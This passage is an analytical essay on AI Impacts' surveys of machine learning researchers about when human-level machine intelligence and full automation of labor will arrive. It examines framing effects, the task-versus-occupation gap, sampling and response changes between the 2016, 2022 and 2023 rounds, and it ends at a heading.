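The estimated change is as large as the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but in the opposite direction. With 49 people, the data are consistent with both a real change of that size and no change at all, so the result isn't evidence that the answers were stable.

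The result is, if anything, a faint hint that individual answers are unstable. If all 49 people had moved their dates back by about fourteen years, even a small panel should have revealed such a regular shift. The fourteen-year change did not stand out, which suggests that individuals moved by very different amounts, and probably in both directions. The hint is only faint because a test on aggregate curves may make little use of the fact that the same people answered twice. People may also have had good reasons to revise their opinions over three years, so scattered changes need not be accidental. A second questionnaire after three weeks would have been much more informative about instability.

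The panel also wasn't representative of the 2016 sample. Of the people who didn't reply in 2019, 29% took their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who replied, and researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. The whole 2016 sample's forecast was 2058 by Zhang and colleagues' method, four years earlier than the forecast the 49 panel members gave in the same survey.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of 2018 conference authors, whose 50% year was 2060. The 2016 sample's was 2058, so the field's forecast seems to have barely changed, although the recontacted researchers had apparently become more doubtful. Both could be true if newcomers to the field were more optimistic than the people already in it. However, the fresh sample was given an easier definition, which only requires machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant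 tasks better than the median paid worker. That alone could account for some of the sixteen years between the fresh sample and the recontacted group.

### No panel for 2022 and 2023

No comparable panel exists for the two surveys that produced the thirteen-year shift. Some people must have answered both, since researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 often published there again in 2022, and Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers had taken one of the earlier surveys. But the data they released is anonymised, and no published analysis matches respondents between the rounds. AI Impacts emailed each invitation as a private link, so the organisers may once have been able to match them.

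An unknown number of people answered both surveys, but Yuen's test treats the two rounds as separate groups. People who answered twice probably gave similar answers each time, which makes the estimated difference between the rounds slightly more precise than the test assumes. The published intervals are therefore, if anything, slightly too wide.

Without a panel of researchers who answered both times, the 2022 and 2023 surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning fresh samples from a population at different times. They can show that the distribution of opinion changed, provided both samples come from the same population, but not which researchers changed their forecasts.

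Different changes in individual answers can produce the same shift in the average forecast. In a hypothetical field of ten researchers, five expected HLMI by 2040 and five by 2080 when asked in 2022. In 2023, seven said 2040 and three said 2080, which moved the average date eight years earlier. Two people may have switched from 2080 to 2040 while the other eight kept their answers. Or four may have switched to the earlier date and two to the later one, so that six of the ten changed their minds and most of the changes cancelled out. It's also possible that nobody changed their mind, and two researchers who said 2080 retired and were replaced by two graduates who said 2040.

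All three cases produce the same pair of survey results, and larger samples would not help to tell the cases apart. If the same ten people are in the field throughout, at least two of them must have changed their answer. Likewise, if the population stayed the same between the real surveys, a shift as large as the one in the HLMI forecasts means that at least some researchers came to expect HLMI sooner.

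## Asking for years or asking for probabilities

The two framings of the HLMI question produce very different dates. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The combined figure is 24 years.

Changing the wording within one survey moves the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the two surveys. If the wording had a different effect in 2022 than in 2023, it could have created or hidden some of that shift.

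### One opinion, two answers

AI Impacts (2022) asked half of respondents "How many years until you expect" each probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the other half "How likely is it that HLMI exists" after each number of years. Someone with a settled opinion would give the same probability curve either way. For example, a respondent who answers "20 years" for a 50% probability on the first form should answer "50%" for "in 20 years" on the second.

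As a group, respondents gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities at fixed years than when asked for years at fixed probabilities. Adamczewski gives the median answers in the 2023 fixed-years half as 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. In the other half, the medians were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance, half as long in each case. At 20 years, the two halves differ by 20 percentage points (30% and 50%), about double the difference of roughly ten points between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts.

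The effect extends beyond HLMI. Adamczewski's example is the automation of retail sales work. The median respondent in the fixed-years half gave it a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of respondents in the other half put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

The two question formats also gave different results in 2016. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reported a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but people asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of 30%. The 2016 medians also suggest that the effect is larger for more distant milestones. Both halves of the respondents gave a 50% chance of automating truck drivers' work within ten years. For surgeons' work, the 50% point was 30 years away in one half and 50 in the other. For AI researchers' work, the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% point at 50 years, while the fixed-years half gave a 10% chance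 by then.

For narrow tasks, the pattern is less consistent. Rethink Priorities researcher Levermore (2023) compared ten of the 2016 tasks across the two framings. The fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two, so he disputes AI Impacts' claim that the effect is consistent. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the effect seems strongest where respondents have the least information.

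### Possible reasons for the gap

Chance does not explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the framings at random to large groups and the gap has appeared in all three rounds. Curve fitting does not explain it either, since the gap is there in the raw answers. The gap is also not limited to AI researchers. AI Impacts had earlier tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and saw the same effect for most of them.

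The fixed-years questions for other milestones use 10, 20 and 50 years. A typo in 2016 changed the 50 to 40 for HLMI, and AI Impacts has kept the 40 so that the rounds stay comparable. The typo can't be the cause of the framing effect, because the effect also appears for occupations, where the last horizon is 50 years.

The remaining explanations concern how people read and answer the questions. The published reports on the three rounds don't test any of the three below.

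First, a respondent might misread the three horizons as separate periods and divide 100% among them. If she writes 20%, 30% and 50%, her cumulative probabilities are 20%, 50% and 100%, but the software will produce a much later forecast from her answers. This does seem to happen, and Grace and colleagues have a cleaning rule for it. They drop an answer if its probabilities add up to 100% and the respondent gave falling probabilities on another question. The rule removed 117 answers in 2023, but it misses anyone who misreads the question and happens to write rising numbers every time. Still, misreading would have to be far more common than the detected cases to move a median from 50% to 30%.

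A second possibility is that the fixed-probabilities question implies that HLMI will arrive. When asked for the year the chance will reach 90%, a respondent who doubts it ever will has to write "never" or make up a very large number. On the fixed-years form, she can answer 5% for all three dates. The 2023 answers partly fit this explanation. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave HLMI a chance of 10% or less within 40 years, whereas about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected the chance to pass 10% within 20 years. But the groups also differ in the middle of the distribution, among people who are not especially sceptical, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

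Third, the numbers in the question may influence people's answers. Someone given 10, 20 and 40 years may start with a low percentage and work upwards, leaving room at the top, while someone given 10%, 50% and 90% may start with a small number of years. This would be easy to test by giving some respondents 20, 50 and 100 years instead. If their probability for 20 years were lower than the usual 30%, the list of horizons would be affecting their answers.

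### Why a steady bias cancels

None of this has to be settled to judge the shift between the rounds. Call the horizon that researchers would give under some ideal wording *H*. Suppose the fixed-probabilities framing shortens it by *a* years and the fixed-years framing lengthens it by *b*. The change within each framing is then

fixed-probabilities: (*H*₂₀₂₂ − *a*) − (*H*₂₀₂₃ − *a*) = *H*₂₀₂₂ − *H*₂₀₂₃

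fixed-years: (*H*₂₀₂₂ + *b*) − (*H*₂₀₂₃ + *b*) = *H*₂₀₂₂ − *H*₂₀₂₃

The biases cancel even though nobody knows *a* or *b*. For them to cancel in the combined forecast, each framing must also make up about the same share of the sample in both rounds.

The 2023 survey had 875 fixed-probabilities answers and 837 fixed-years answers, a split of 51% to 49%. Moving the entire sample from one framing to the other would change the forecast by 17 years, so moving one percent of it would change the forecast by roughly two months. The uneven split therefore made the combined forecast about two months earlier than an even split would have.

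Random assignment of the 461 people who answered in 2022 would typically miss an even split by two or three percentage points, which would shift the forecast by less than half a year. Exclusions could add to the imbalance, but the rule about probabilities adding up to 100% removed about 0.5% of all timing answers in 2022 and 0.7% in 2023, all from the fixed-years half. An imbalance could account for the thirteen-year change only if something like 75% of the sample had switched framing.

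Grace and colleagues make the same point with a shorter argument. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the combined 2022 figure of 37, which they say demonstrates "a substantial shift of predictions closer to the present". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because the average of two curves always reaches 50% somewhere between the points where the two curves do. If opinion had been the same in both rounds, any mixture of the framings in 2022 would have given a horizon between 17 and 34 years, and 37 is outside that range.

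But the margin is only three years, and part of it comes from the year that passed between the surveys. Thirty-four years from 2023 is 2057, and the 2022 forecast was 2059 or 2060, depending on the version, so the margin in calendar years is two or three. Sampling error could easily account for a difference that small. The comparison shows that a change in the mix can't explain the whole fall, but it isn't evidence of a substantial shift in opinion. It also compares one framing with a blend of both, when the natural comparison is between the same framing in each survey.

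### The 2022 answers, split by framing

The numbers for that comparison have been public since the day after the 2022 survey closed. In her announcement, Grace gave the aggregate forecast as 29 years for people who answered in years and 46 years for people who answered in probabilities. Next to the 2023 figures they look like this:

| Framing | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change in horizon | Change in calendar year |
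|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 29 years (2051) | 17 years (2040) | 12 years shorter | 11 years earlier |
| Fixed-years | 46 years (2068) | 34 years (2057) | 12 years shorter | 11 years earlier |
| Combined | 37 years (2059) | 24 years (2047) | 13 years shorter | 12 years earlier |

The horizon shortened by twelve years both in the group asked for years and in the group asked for probabilities. This agreement between separate groups is much better evidence than the comparison of 34 with 37.

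The two changes probably match a little less closely than they appear to. Grace's figures were preliminary, and the corrections that later moved the combined forecast from 2059 to 2060 may have moved the split figures too. All the figures are also rounded to whole years, so either change could really be eleven or thirteen years. Rounding may also explain why the combined forecast moved a year more than either half, though averaging curves of different shapes could have the same effect.

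For the fixed-probabilities half, Yuen's test had already shown a 12.5-year fall in the trimmed mean, which agrees with the table. That test left out the fixed-years half, but a rough estimate is possible. In 2023 the middle 70% of this half's answers for 40 years ran from 10% to 95%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If the spread was similar in 2022, when this half had about 230 people, the standard error of the average probability was about 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 points in 2023. Near 50%, the 2023 average rises by about one percentage point a year, and the 2022 curve was probably a little flatter, so the standard error of the change is about three years. A fall of eleven or twelve years is nearly four times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation here too.

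The framing effect stayed at 17 years in both rounds but grew as a ratio, from 1.6 (46 years against 29) to 2 (34 against 17). This matters for the cancellation argument, which assumed that the bias adds or subtracts a fixed number of years. If the fixed-years question instead multiplies people's horizons by 1.6, a horizon of 17 years in one half should have gone with about 27 in the other, not 34. On that view, the fixed-years half moved less than expected, with its horizon shortening by 26%, compared with 41% in the other half.

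There is no strong reason to prefer one measure to the other. The effect seems at least partly proportional in the 2016 medians, where the gap is small for truck drivers and large for AI researchers. In the 2022 and 2023 figures it looks more like a fixed number of years, but they are uncertain enough to fit either. The forecast moved earlier in both halves whichever measure is right, but it is unclear whether horizons shortened by a quarter or by two fifths.

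A longer comparison is possible with the raw medians from 2016, which don't depend on fitted curves at all:

| Median answer for HLMI | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | 50% |

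In the fixed-probabilities half, the median date for a 50% chance moved from 2056 to 2043. In the fixed-years half, the date with a median probability of 30% also moved from 2056 to 2043. The date for a 10% chance moved three years earlier in both. These medians don't show how much of the movement came after 2022, although the combined forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Over the longer period, the forecasts under the two framings moved by similar amounts, as they should if each framing has a fairly stable bias.

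### Which framing is more accurate

Knowing which question gets better forecasts would help readers choose between 2040 and 2057. Nobody can check the HLMI forecasts until HLMI arrives or one of the dates passes, so the only available evidence comes from forecasts of nearer milestones.

In February 2023, Levermore scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, using the median answers from the fixed-probabilities half. By his count, AI systems had publicly accomplished ten of the tasks, and the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the task was accomplished and 0 if not. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

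He couldn't score the fixed-years half in early 2023 because its shortest horizon was ten years, which ended in 2026. He therefore had a result for only one framing and couldn't compare the two.

One of his experiments bears indirectly on the question. Making every forecast 1.5 times as distant worsened the score to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and making every forecast 1.5 times nearer worsened it to 0.29. If the fixed-years framing mainly leads people to forecast later dates, the more distant forecasts are a crude stand-in for it, and they scored worse than the originals.

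That is weak support for the fixed-probabilities framing. In Levermore's sample of ten tasks, the fixed-years framing gave later dates only half the time, so stretching all 32 forecasts exaggerates the difference. His method also rounds probabilities down to the nearest one that respondents gave, and he says his judgements about which tasks counted were somewhat subjective. A score of 0.21 isn't impressive, either. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, matching the ten successes out of 32, would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known that percentage in 2016, but the comparison shows how little of the score comes from telling easier tasks from harder ones.

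The fixed-probabilities half gave 15 of the tasks in Levermore's table a median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance, so about seven or eight of them should have been feasible by 2026. He judged that AI systems had already managed six by February 2023, with more than three years to go, so the forecasts for this group, at least, don't look too early. The fixed-years half gave one of the 15, composing a song good enough for the US top 40, only a 27.5% chance within ten years. If its answers for the other tasks were similarly low, they were probably too cautious.

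The ten-year forecasts from 2016 have now come due, so the two framings can be compared directly on the same tasks. Even if one proved clearly more accurate, that would be weak evidence about which to trust for HLMI. Levermore warns that accuracy on near-term milestones may not carry over to distant ones, and the framing effect seems to be largest for distant milestones.

### The date and the change in the date

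Averaging the two framings is reasonable when it is unclear which is better. AI Impacts says it asked in several ways to reduce noise from "unknown framing biases", and Adamczewski also favours combining them, though he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends this much on wording. The average is still a compromise. If AI Impacts had used only one form of the question in 2023, the same opinions would have produced a headline of either 2040 or 2057.

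The change between the rounds is better supported than either date. It was about eleven years with both forms of the question. A reader can accept it without knowing which framing is closer to what researchers really think, as long as each framing distorted the answers in much the same way both times.

The steady gap of 17 years is some evidence of that, but it wouldn't show a distortion that both halves shared. For instance, AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions in 2023. If that made everyone give slightly earlier dates, the gap would stay the same. Differences between the people who responded in 2022 and 2023 could also have shifted both halves, because random assignment only makes the two halves within each survey alike.

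## All tasks or all occupations

The forecast depends far more on whether respondents are asked about tasks or occupations than on whether they are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 24 years and a 50% chance of FAOL within 93 years. This 69-year gap is about four times the 17-year gap between the year and probability framings. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups who answered them should have held similar opinions.

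The size of the change between the surveys also depends on the question: the forecast moved by 13 years for all tasks and by 48 years for all occupations. If both questions are about the same event, these figures can't both be the amount by which opinion about its timing changed.

### Why the two dates should be close

The gap was already present in the first survey, in 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) reported forecasts of 45 years for HLMI and 122 for FAOL. They had asked about occupations as another way to find out when people expected HLMI, and they called the question "logically similar".

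The argument for this is short. Doing a job is a task, or at least a bundle of tasks that includes fitting the parts together. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do every job better and more cheaply too, so FAOL must have arrived by the time HLMI does. The reverse doesn't quite follow, because people also do things outside any job, though most of those have a paid equivalent. HLMI is therefore the slightly harder milestone, and a consistent forecaster should have, for any year *t*,

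*P*(FAOL by *t*) ≥ *P*(HLMI by *t*)

The raw 2023 answers in Adamczewski's report show the opposite throughout:

| 2023 answers | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Median years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Mean chance within 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Mean chance within 20 years | 35% | 12% |
| Mean chance within the longest period offered | 55% (40 years) | 25% (50 years) |

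The median respondent asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent asked about HLMI gave it a 50% chance within 20 years.

The forecasts for single occupations are just as hard to reconcile with the forecast for HLMI. In the 2023 ranking by Grace and colleagues, HLMI comes before the automation of surgeons' and AI researchers' work. But if machines can do every task by 2047, they can also do the tasks in both of those jobs by then.

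Even within the FAOL group, the answers aren't always consistent. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia put the full automation of labor 104 years away and the automation of AI researchers' work 109 years away, even though full automation includes AI research. There were few respondents, and curve fitting or skipped questions could have produced such a small reversal, but it doesn't suggest that people were working from a careful model of the future.

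### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They point to two differences between the question sets besides the definitions, and suggest that people may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the argument above assumes.

The first difference is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This may add to the gap, since someone who fears a war or a ban on AI research could reasonably give FAOL a later date, but it can't explain most of it. If the two groups agree about an undisrupted world, and any disruption rules out full automation, the FAOL probability is the HLMI probability multiplied by the chance of no disruption. To account for the whole gap over ten years, that chance would have to be 6/18, or about a third. The average respondent would then have to expect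 a two-thirds chance of disruption by 2033, which is extreme. The implied risk is also no higher over twenty years than over ten, although a risk of this kind should accumulate.

The second difference is that respondents forecast when specific occupations would be fully automatable before they reached the FAOL question. They started with truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable, and forecast that too.

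This could matter a great deal, because the date for "all occupations" depends entirely on the hardest one. FAOL respondents have just thought of a very hard case and put a number on it. HLMI respondents haven't been prompted to do this, and may answer for a typical task instead of the most difficult one. If so, the FAOL answers are more carefully considered and the HLMI answers are too early. It is also possible that FAOL respondents are only keeping their answers consistent. Someone who has written 10 years for truck drivers, 30 for surgeons and 60 for the last occupation can hardly write less than 60 for all of them, even if each number was a guess.

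AI Impacts could measure how much the preceding questions about specific occupations affect FAOL forecasts by asking some respondents about FAOL without them. Those questions probably don't fully explain why FAOL forecasts are later than HLMI forecasts, though, since the forecasts for surgeons and AI researchers are also later than those for HLMI.

The remaining possibility is that respondents may picture different kinds of work when they read "task" and "occupation". AI researchers work on narrowly defined tasks, such as transcribing speech or classifying images, where the inputs are known and someone can score the output. An occupation also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with whatever goes wrong and being responsible for the result. A researcher who thinks of "every task" as a long list of benchmarks could expect machines to complete the list decades before they can replace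 a surgeon.

An earlier survey gives this some support. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and defined human tasks as everything people are currently paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years. The question was about paid work but used the word "task", and the answers are much closer to the HLMI forecasts than to the FAOL ones.

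The same survey suggests that people expect the last few tasks to take a long time, because they expect going from 90% to 99% of tasks to take as long as reaching 90%. Some HLMI respondents may therefore have read "every task" as "nearly every task". The FAOL group could not easily read their question that way, because it asked about the last occupation. This comparison is only suggestive, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed a different population and found that forecasts varied with the conference people attended.

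The occupations that people named as the last to be automated don't fit well with a robotics explanation of the gap, in which HLMI respondents picture mental work and FAOL respondents picture physical work such as plumbing. In 2023 the largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49 and the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Apart from healthcare and parts of the last group, these are mostly desk and research jobs. Respondents may have been flattering their own profession, or they may have had AI researchers in mind because the survey had just asked about them.

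The phrase "full automation of labor" may also make respondents think about adoption. Someone who pictures mass unemployment might add time to their forecast for licensing rules, unions and customers who prefer a human, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The run-up and the different mental pictures seem the most plausible of these explanations, and they probably reinforce each other. But no published experiment separates their effects, so it is unclear which of the two dates is closer to what researchers would say after thinking it through.

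### Both horizons fell by about a third

As with the two framings, the change between the rounds may be sounder than either date. The 48-year fall looks much less different from the 13-year fall when both are expressed as a share of the horizon:

| | 2022 horizon | 2023 horizon | Fall | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | 14 years | 37% |
| FAOL | 142 years | 93 years | 49 years | 35% |

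With the older 2022 figure of 37 years, the HLMI horizon also shortened by 35%. In 2022 the FAOL horizon was 3.7 times the HLMI horizon. At the same ratio, the 2023 HLMI horizon of 24 years would correspond to a FAOL horizon of 90 years, or 2113. The actual forecast was 2116.

On this view, FAOL's larger fall in years needs no separate explanation. Whatever makes people's horizons almost four times as long when they think about occupations also makes the change in years almost four times as large. Different people answered the two questions, so their agreement would be good evidence that horizons generally shortened by about a third, if the FAOL figure were as reliable as the HLMI one.

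### Why the 48-year figure is less reliable

The 2022 sample for FAOL had only 202 answers, and opinion about FAOL is unusually polarised. Adamczewski plotted the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 from the 2023 respondents' curves and found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. He found no such split for HLMI in any year.

With opinion divided like this, the average mostly reflects how many people are in each cluster. If one person out of 202 moved from the bottom cluster to the top, the average would rise by half a percentage point. The 48-year fall corresponds to only about six percentage points, so roughly a dozen people in the 2022 sample making that move could account for it. The ten-point HLMI shift would require about 46 people out of 461 to do the same.

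If individual probabilities around the 50% year have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between the rounds is about three points for FAOL and two for HLMI. The FAOL shift is then around two standard errors and the HLMI shift around five. This rough calculation covers the combined forecasts. Yuen's test gave a clearer result for the fixed-probabilities half alone.

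AI Impacts asked the other half of the FAOL sample how likely FAOL was within periods of up to 50 years. In 2023, their average for 50 years was only 25%, and most of them never gave a date by which FAOL had a 50% chance of happening. That date comes from the gamma curve, which extends three small probabilities far beyond 50 years.

The median answers in 2023 were 0%, 2% and 10%. A few similar answers show how little these numbers determine the later part of the curve. Each row below gives a gamma curve that passes through 10% at 50 years, with the shape *k* set to 3, 2 or 1, and the near-term values rounded to whole percentages:

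| Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | Chance within 93 years | 50% chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10% | 34% | 121 years |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 158 years |
| 2% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 329 years |

Someone who thinks FAOL is very unlikely before 2043 would hardly notice the difference between these rows, but their 50% points differ by more than two centuries. Oddly, the respondent who gives FAOL the highest chance within twenty years gets the latest 50% date. This is much less of a problem for HLMI, because respondents already gave it a 55% chance within 40 years, on average.

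Averaging probabilities reduces the effect, but the chance within 93 years still ranges from 18% to 34%. Respondents who answered in years stated their 50% points directly, so the fall of about 36 calendar years in their trimmed mean is a better guide than the combined figure of 48.

### Regression to the mean

Measuring from 2022 also makes the fall look larger, because more than half of it only reverses the rise between 2016 and 2022.

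An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, because chance often contributed to the high result. This effect, called regression to the mean, can produce a fall between two surveys even when opinion hasn't changed. If the 2022 sample happened to include too many people from the sceptical cluster, some of the 48-year fall came from the 2023 sample having a more typical mix.

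The size of the fall in the forecast date depends on what researchers really thought in 2022. If opinion was the same in 2016 and 2022, and the dates from those surveys, 2138 and 2164, differ only by chance, then an average weighted by the number of answers (97 and 202) gives 2156. The fall to 2116 in 2023 is then 40 years. Using the 2016 date alone as the estimate of opinion in 2022 would make the fall 22 years.

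Researchers may also have become more pessimistic by 2022. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with 2016, 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023, as did truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. If researchers had become more pessimistic, more of the 2022 peak and the later fall reflected a real change in opinion. The fourth round's FAOL date was even earlier, 2098, so the 2022 sample is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

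Between 2016 and 2023, the HLMI horizon fell by 47%, from 45 years to 24, while the FAOL horizon fell by only 24%, from 122 years to 93. Both horizons fell by a third between 2022 and 2023, but that match depends partly on a 2022 FAOL figure that may have been too high.

### From truck drivers to AI researchers

The forecasts for single occupations show where the FAOL group changed its answers. These are the changes in the trimmed mean for a 50% chance, from the fixed-probabilities half of each sample:

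| Occupation | Fall in horizon, 2022 to 2023 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.14 years | −2.68 to 2.40 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.48 years | 1.01 to 5.94 |
| Surgeon | 5.92 years | 0.29 to 11.55 |
| AI researcher | 21.84 years | 8.63 to 35.06 |
| Respondent's own "last occupation" | 31.73 years | 4.52 to 58.95 |

The horizon for truck drivers didn't change. It became shorter for retail salespeople and surgeons, but 1.2 years of each drop is the time between the surveys. Subtracting that leaves 2.3 years for salespeople and 4.7 for surgeons, and both intervals then include zero. The calendar date moved clearly only for AI researchers, by about 21 years, and for the last occupation, by about 31. In the combined forecast, which also includes the fixed-years half, the dates for all four named occupations moved earlier.

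The change in the forecast for the job of AI researcher is the most informative of these because it is large, the respondents know the job firsthand, and it doesn't depend on how people interpret "all occupations". AI Impacts put the change in the combined forecast at 25 years, close to the 22 years in the table.

The falls of 32 and 38 years are best treated as one finding, because respondents gave the "last occupation" forecast immediately before the one for FAOL, and anyone who answers consistently should give nearly the same number for both. The "last occupation" forecasts also cover different jobs, because each respondent chose her own. A researcher who would have named novelists in 2022 might have named judges in 2023.

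Longer horizons tend to fall by more years, roughly as they would if all had shrunk by the same proportion, but truck driving doesn't follow the pattern. In 2016, respondents expected it in about 11 years. A third off that would be nearly four years, more than the upper end of its interval. Respondents seem to have revised some forecasts much more than others, and the unchanged date for truck drivers suggests the 2023 sample wasn't simply more optimistic about everything.

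### Which figure gets reported

Most people who hear about the survey hear only about HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 scholarly articles that cite the preprint, the first two pages of results in Google Scholar. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This was a quick check of academic citations, and seven articles is a small sample.

He didn't examine press coverage, which also seems to emphasize HLMI over FAOL. The headline of PYMNTS's article, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, gives only the HLMI date. VentureBeat's article gives the 10% and 50% years for HLMI (2027 and 2047) near the top, but only the 10% year for FAOL (2037). The 50% year for FAOL, 2116, appears further down.

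AI Impacts contributed to this in 2022, when it announced only the HLMI date. Grace acknowledged "biasedly" leaving the FAOL answers out of the headline figure, and AI Impacts warned on its results page that the figure was probably lower than an overall estimate would be. The survey team put both dates in the abstract in 2018 and again for the 2023 results, but most of the articles in Adamczewski's sample that reported a date still used the earlier one.

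### The case for a single forecast

Adamczewski's remedy is to treat the two questions as two wordings of one question, pool the answers and give each wording equal weight. The merged forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 that machines can do all tasks or occupations, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI forecast reaches 50% at about the time the merged one reaches 20%.

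His main argument is practical: one number will end up in the headlines whatever AI Impacts does, and publishing two lets people choose the one that suits them. He also points out that AI Impacts already averages the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ only because of the questions' wording. Anyone who objects in principle to averaging HLMI and FAOL should therefore also object to the published HLMI date.

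Bayesian Investor Blog (2017) noted that most people in the 2016 survey had answered the HLMI question, so the combined figure for all respondents should be below about 84 years, the midpoint between the two questions' medians of 45 and 122. It also took the disagreement as a reason to trust both numbers less, and widened its own 90% interval for human-level AI from roughly 10–300 years to perhaps 8–400 years.

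If HLMI respondents were thinking of benchmarks and FAOL respondents of whole jobs, they were forecasting different events, and the merged date of 2073 is a forecast of neither. If they were forecasting the same event and one group forgot about the hard cases, the average mixes a considered answer with a mistake. The equal weights are also a choice, and using the answers as they came in would give HLMI 69% of the weight and produce an earlier date. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement.

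The merged 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the published 80% date for either question. Merging alone can't cause that, so it must come mainly from his use of the median.

The merged forecast exists only for 2023, so it doesn't directly show the change between the surveys. As a rough estimate, if every respondent's horizon shrank by 35%, the merged horizon would have shrunk by 35% too. It would then have been 77 years in 2022, or 2099, and the headline result would have been that the forecast date moved 26 years earlier. But the forecasts for truck drivers show that horizons didn't all shrink by the same proportion, so the true merged figure for 2022 could be quite different.

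## Who answered in each year

The fourth premise is that the same population answered both surveys. If it didn't, some of the shift in forecasts may come from the change in who responded. The size of that effect depends on how much the mix of respondents changed and how far apart the groups' forecasts are.

### Invitations and rewards

Both surveys went to people who had published the year before. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to half of the NeurIPS and ICML authors because it had split the list at random with another survey team. In 2023, it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

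| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
| Addresses contacted | about 4,271 | 20,066, of which 18,459 worked |
| People who replied | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| People who finished | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |
| Reward | none mentioned | $50 |

The 2023 response rate was 15% excluding addresses that bounced, and 14% including them. AI Impacts doesn't say whether its 2022 figure includes bounced addresses, so the rate fell by between two and three and a half percentage points.

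The response rate fell even though AI Impacts paid each 2023 respondent $50, or donated the same amount, for a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. AI Impacts first offered the payment to 1,003 randomly chosen people and offered nothing to another 1,003. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the other group.

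It is unclear what reward, if any, AI Impacts offered participants in 2022. Neither its first write-up of that round nor the later results page mentions one. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in 2025, says only that the team has experimented over the years with how much to pay.

If the 2022 round was unpaid, paying everyone in 2023 probably made the forecast date later, the opposite of the observed shift. Money should attract people who have no special interest in the future of AI, and this would make the date later if interested researchers expect HLMI sooner than others. The two pilot groups could test this, but Grace and colleagues report only that payment raised the response rate, not whether it changed the forecasts. With perhaps 90 HLMI answers in each group, only a large difference would be detectable.

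In 2022, AI Impacts also made another attempt to build a panel, after the 2019 study, by writing to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 follow-up and giving them the questions they had seen before. Neither 2022 write-up reports panel results, and a panel that ended in 2022 couldn't show who changed their mind afterwards.

### People invited by mistake

Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied in the 2024 round and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, who made up nearly a quarter of the total.

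The 2023 list could have had the same fault. AI Impacts started with about 21,800 authors' names and looked for matching addresses in their papers, other publications and elsewhere. Such a search can easily find someone else with the same name. Grace and colleagues explain in detail why they excluded some answers in 2023, but they don't mention mistaken invitations, so either there were few or nobody checked for them.

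Even a fault as large as the one in 2024 would be unlikely to explain the shift. Suppose 23% of the 2023 respondents were included by mistake, none of the 2022 respondents were, and the real authors still gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The mistaken respondents would then have had to give it a 93% chance by 2060 to raise the average to the roughly 60% that the 2023 curve implies. People who were on a mailing list by accident would have no obvious reason to be that confident.

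### People who left early

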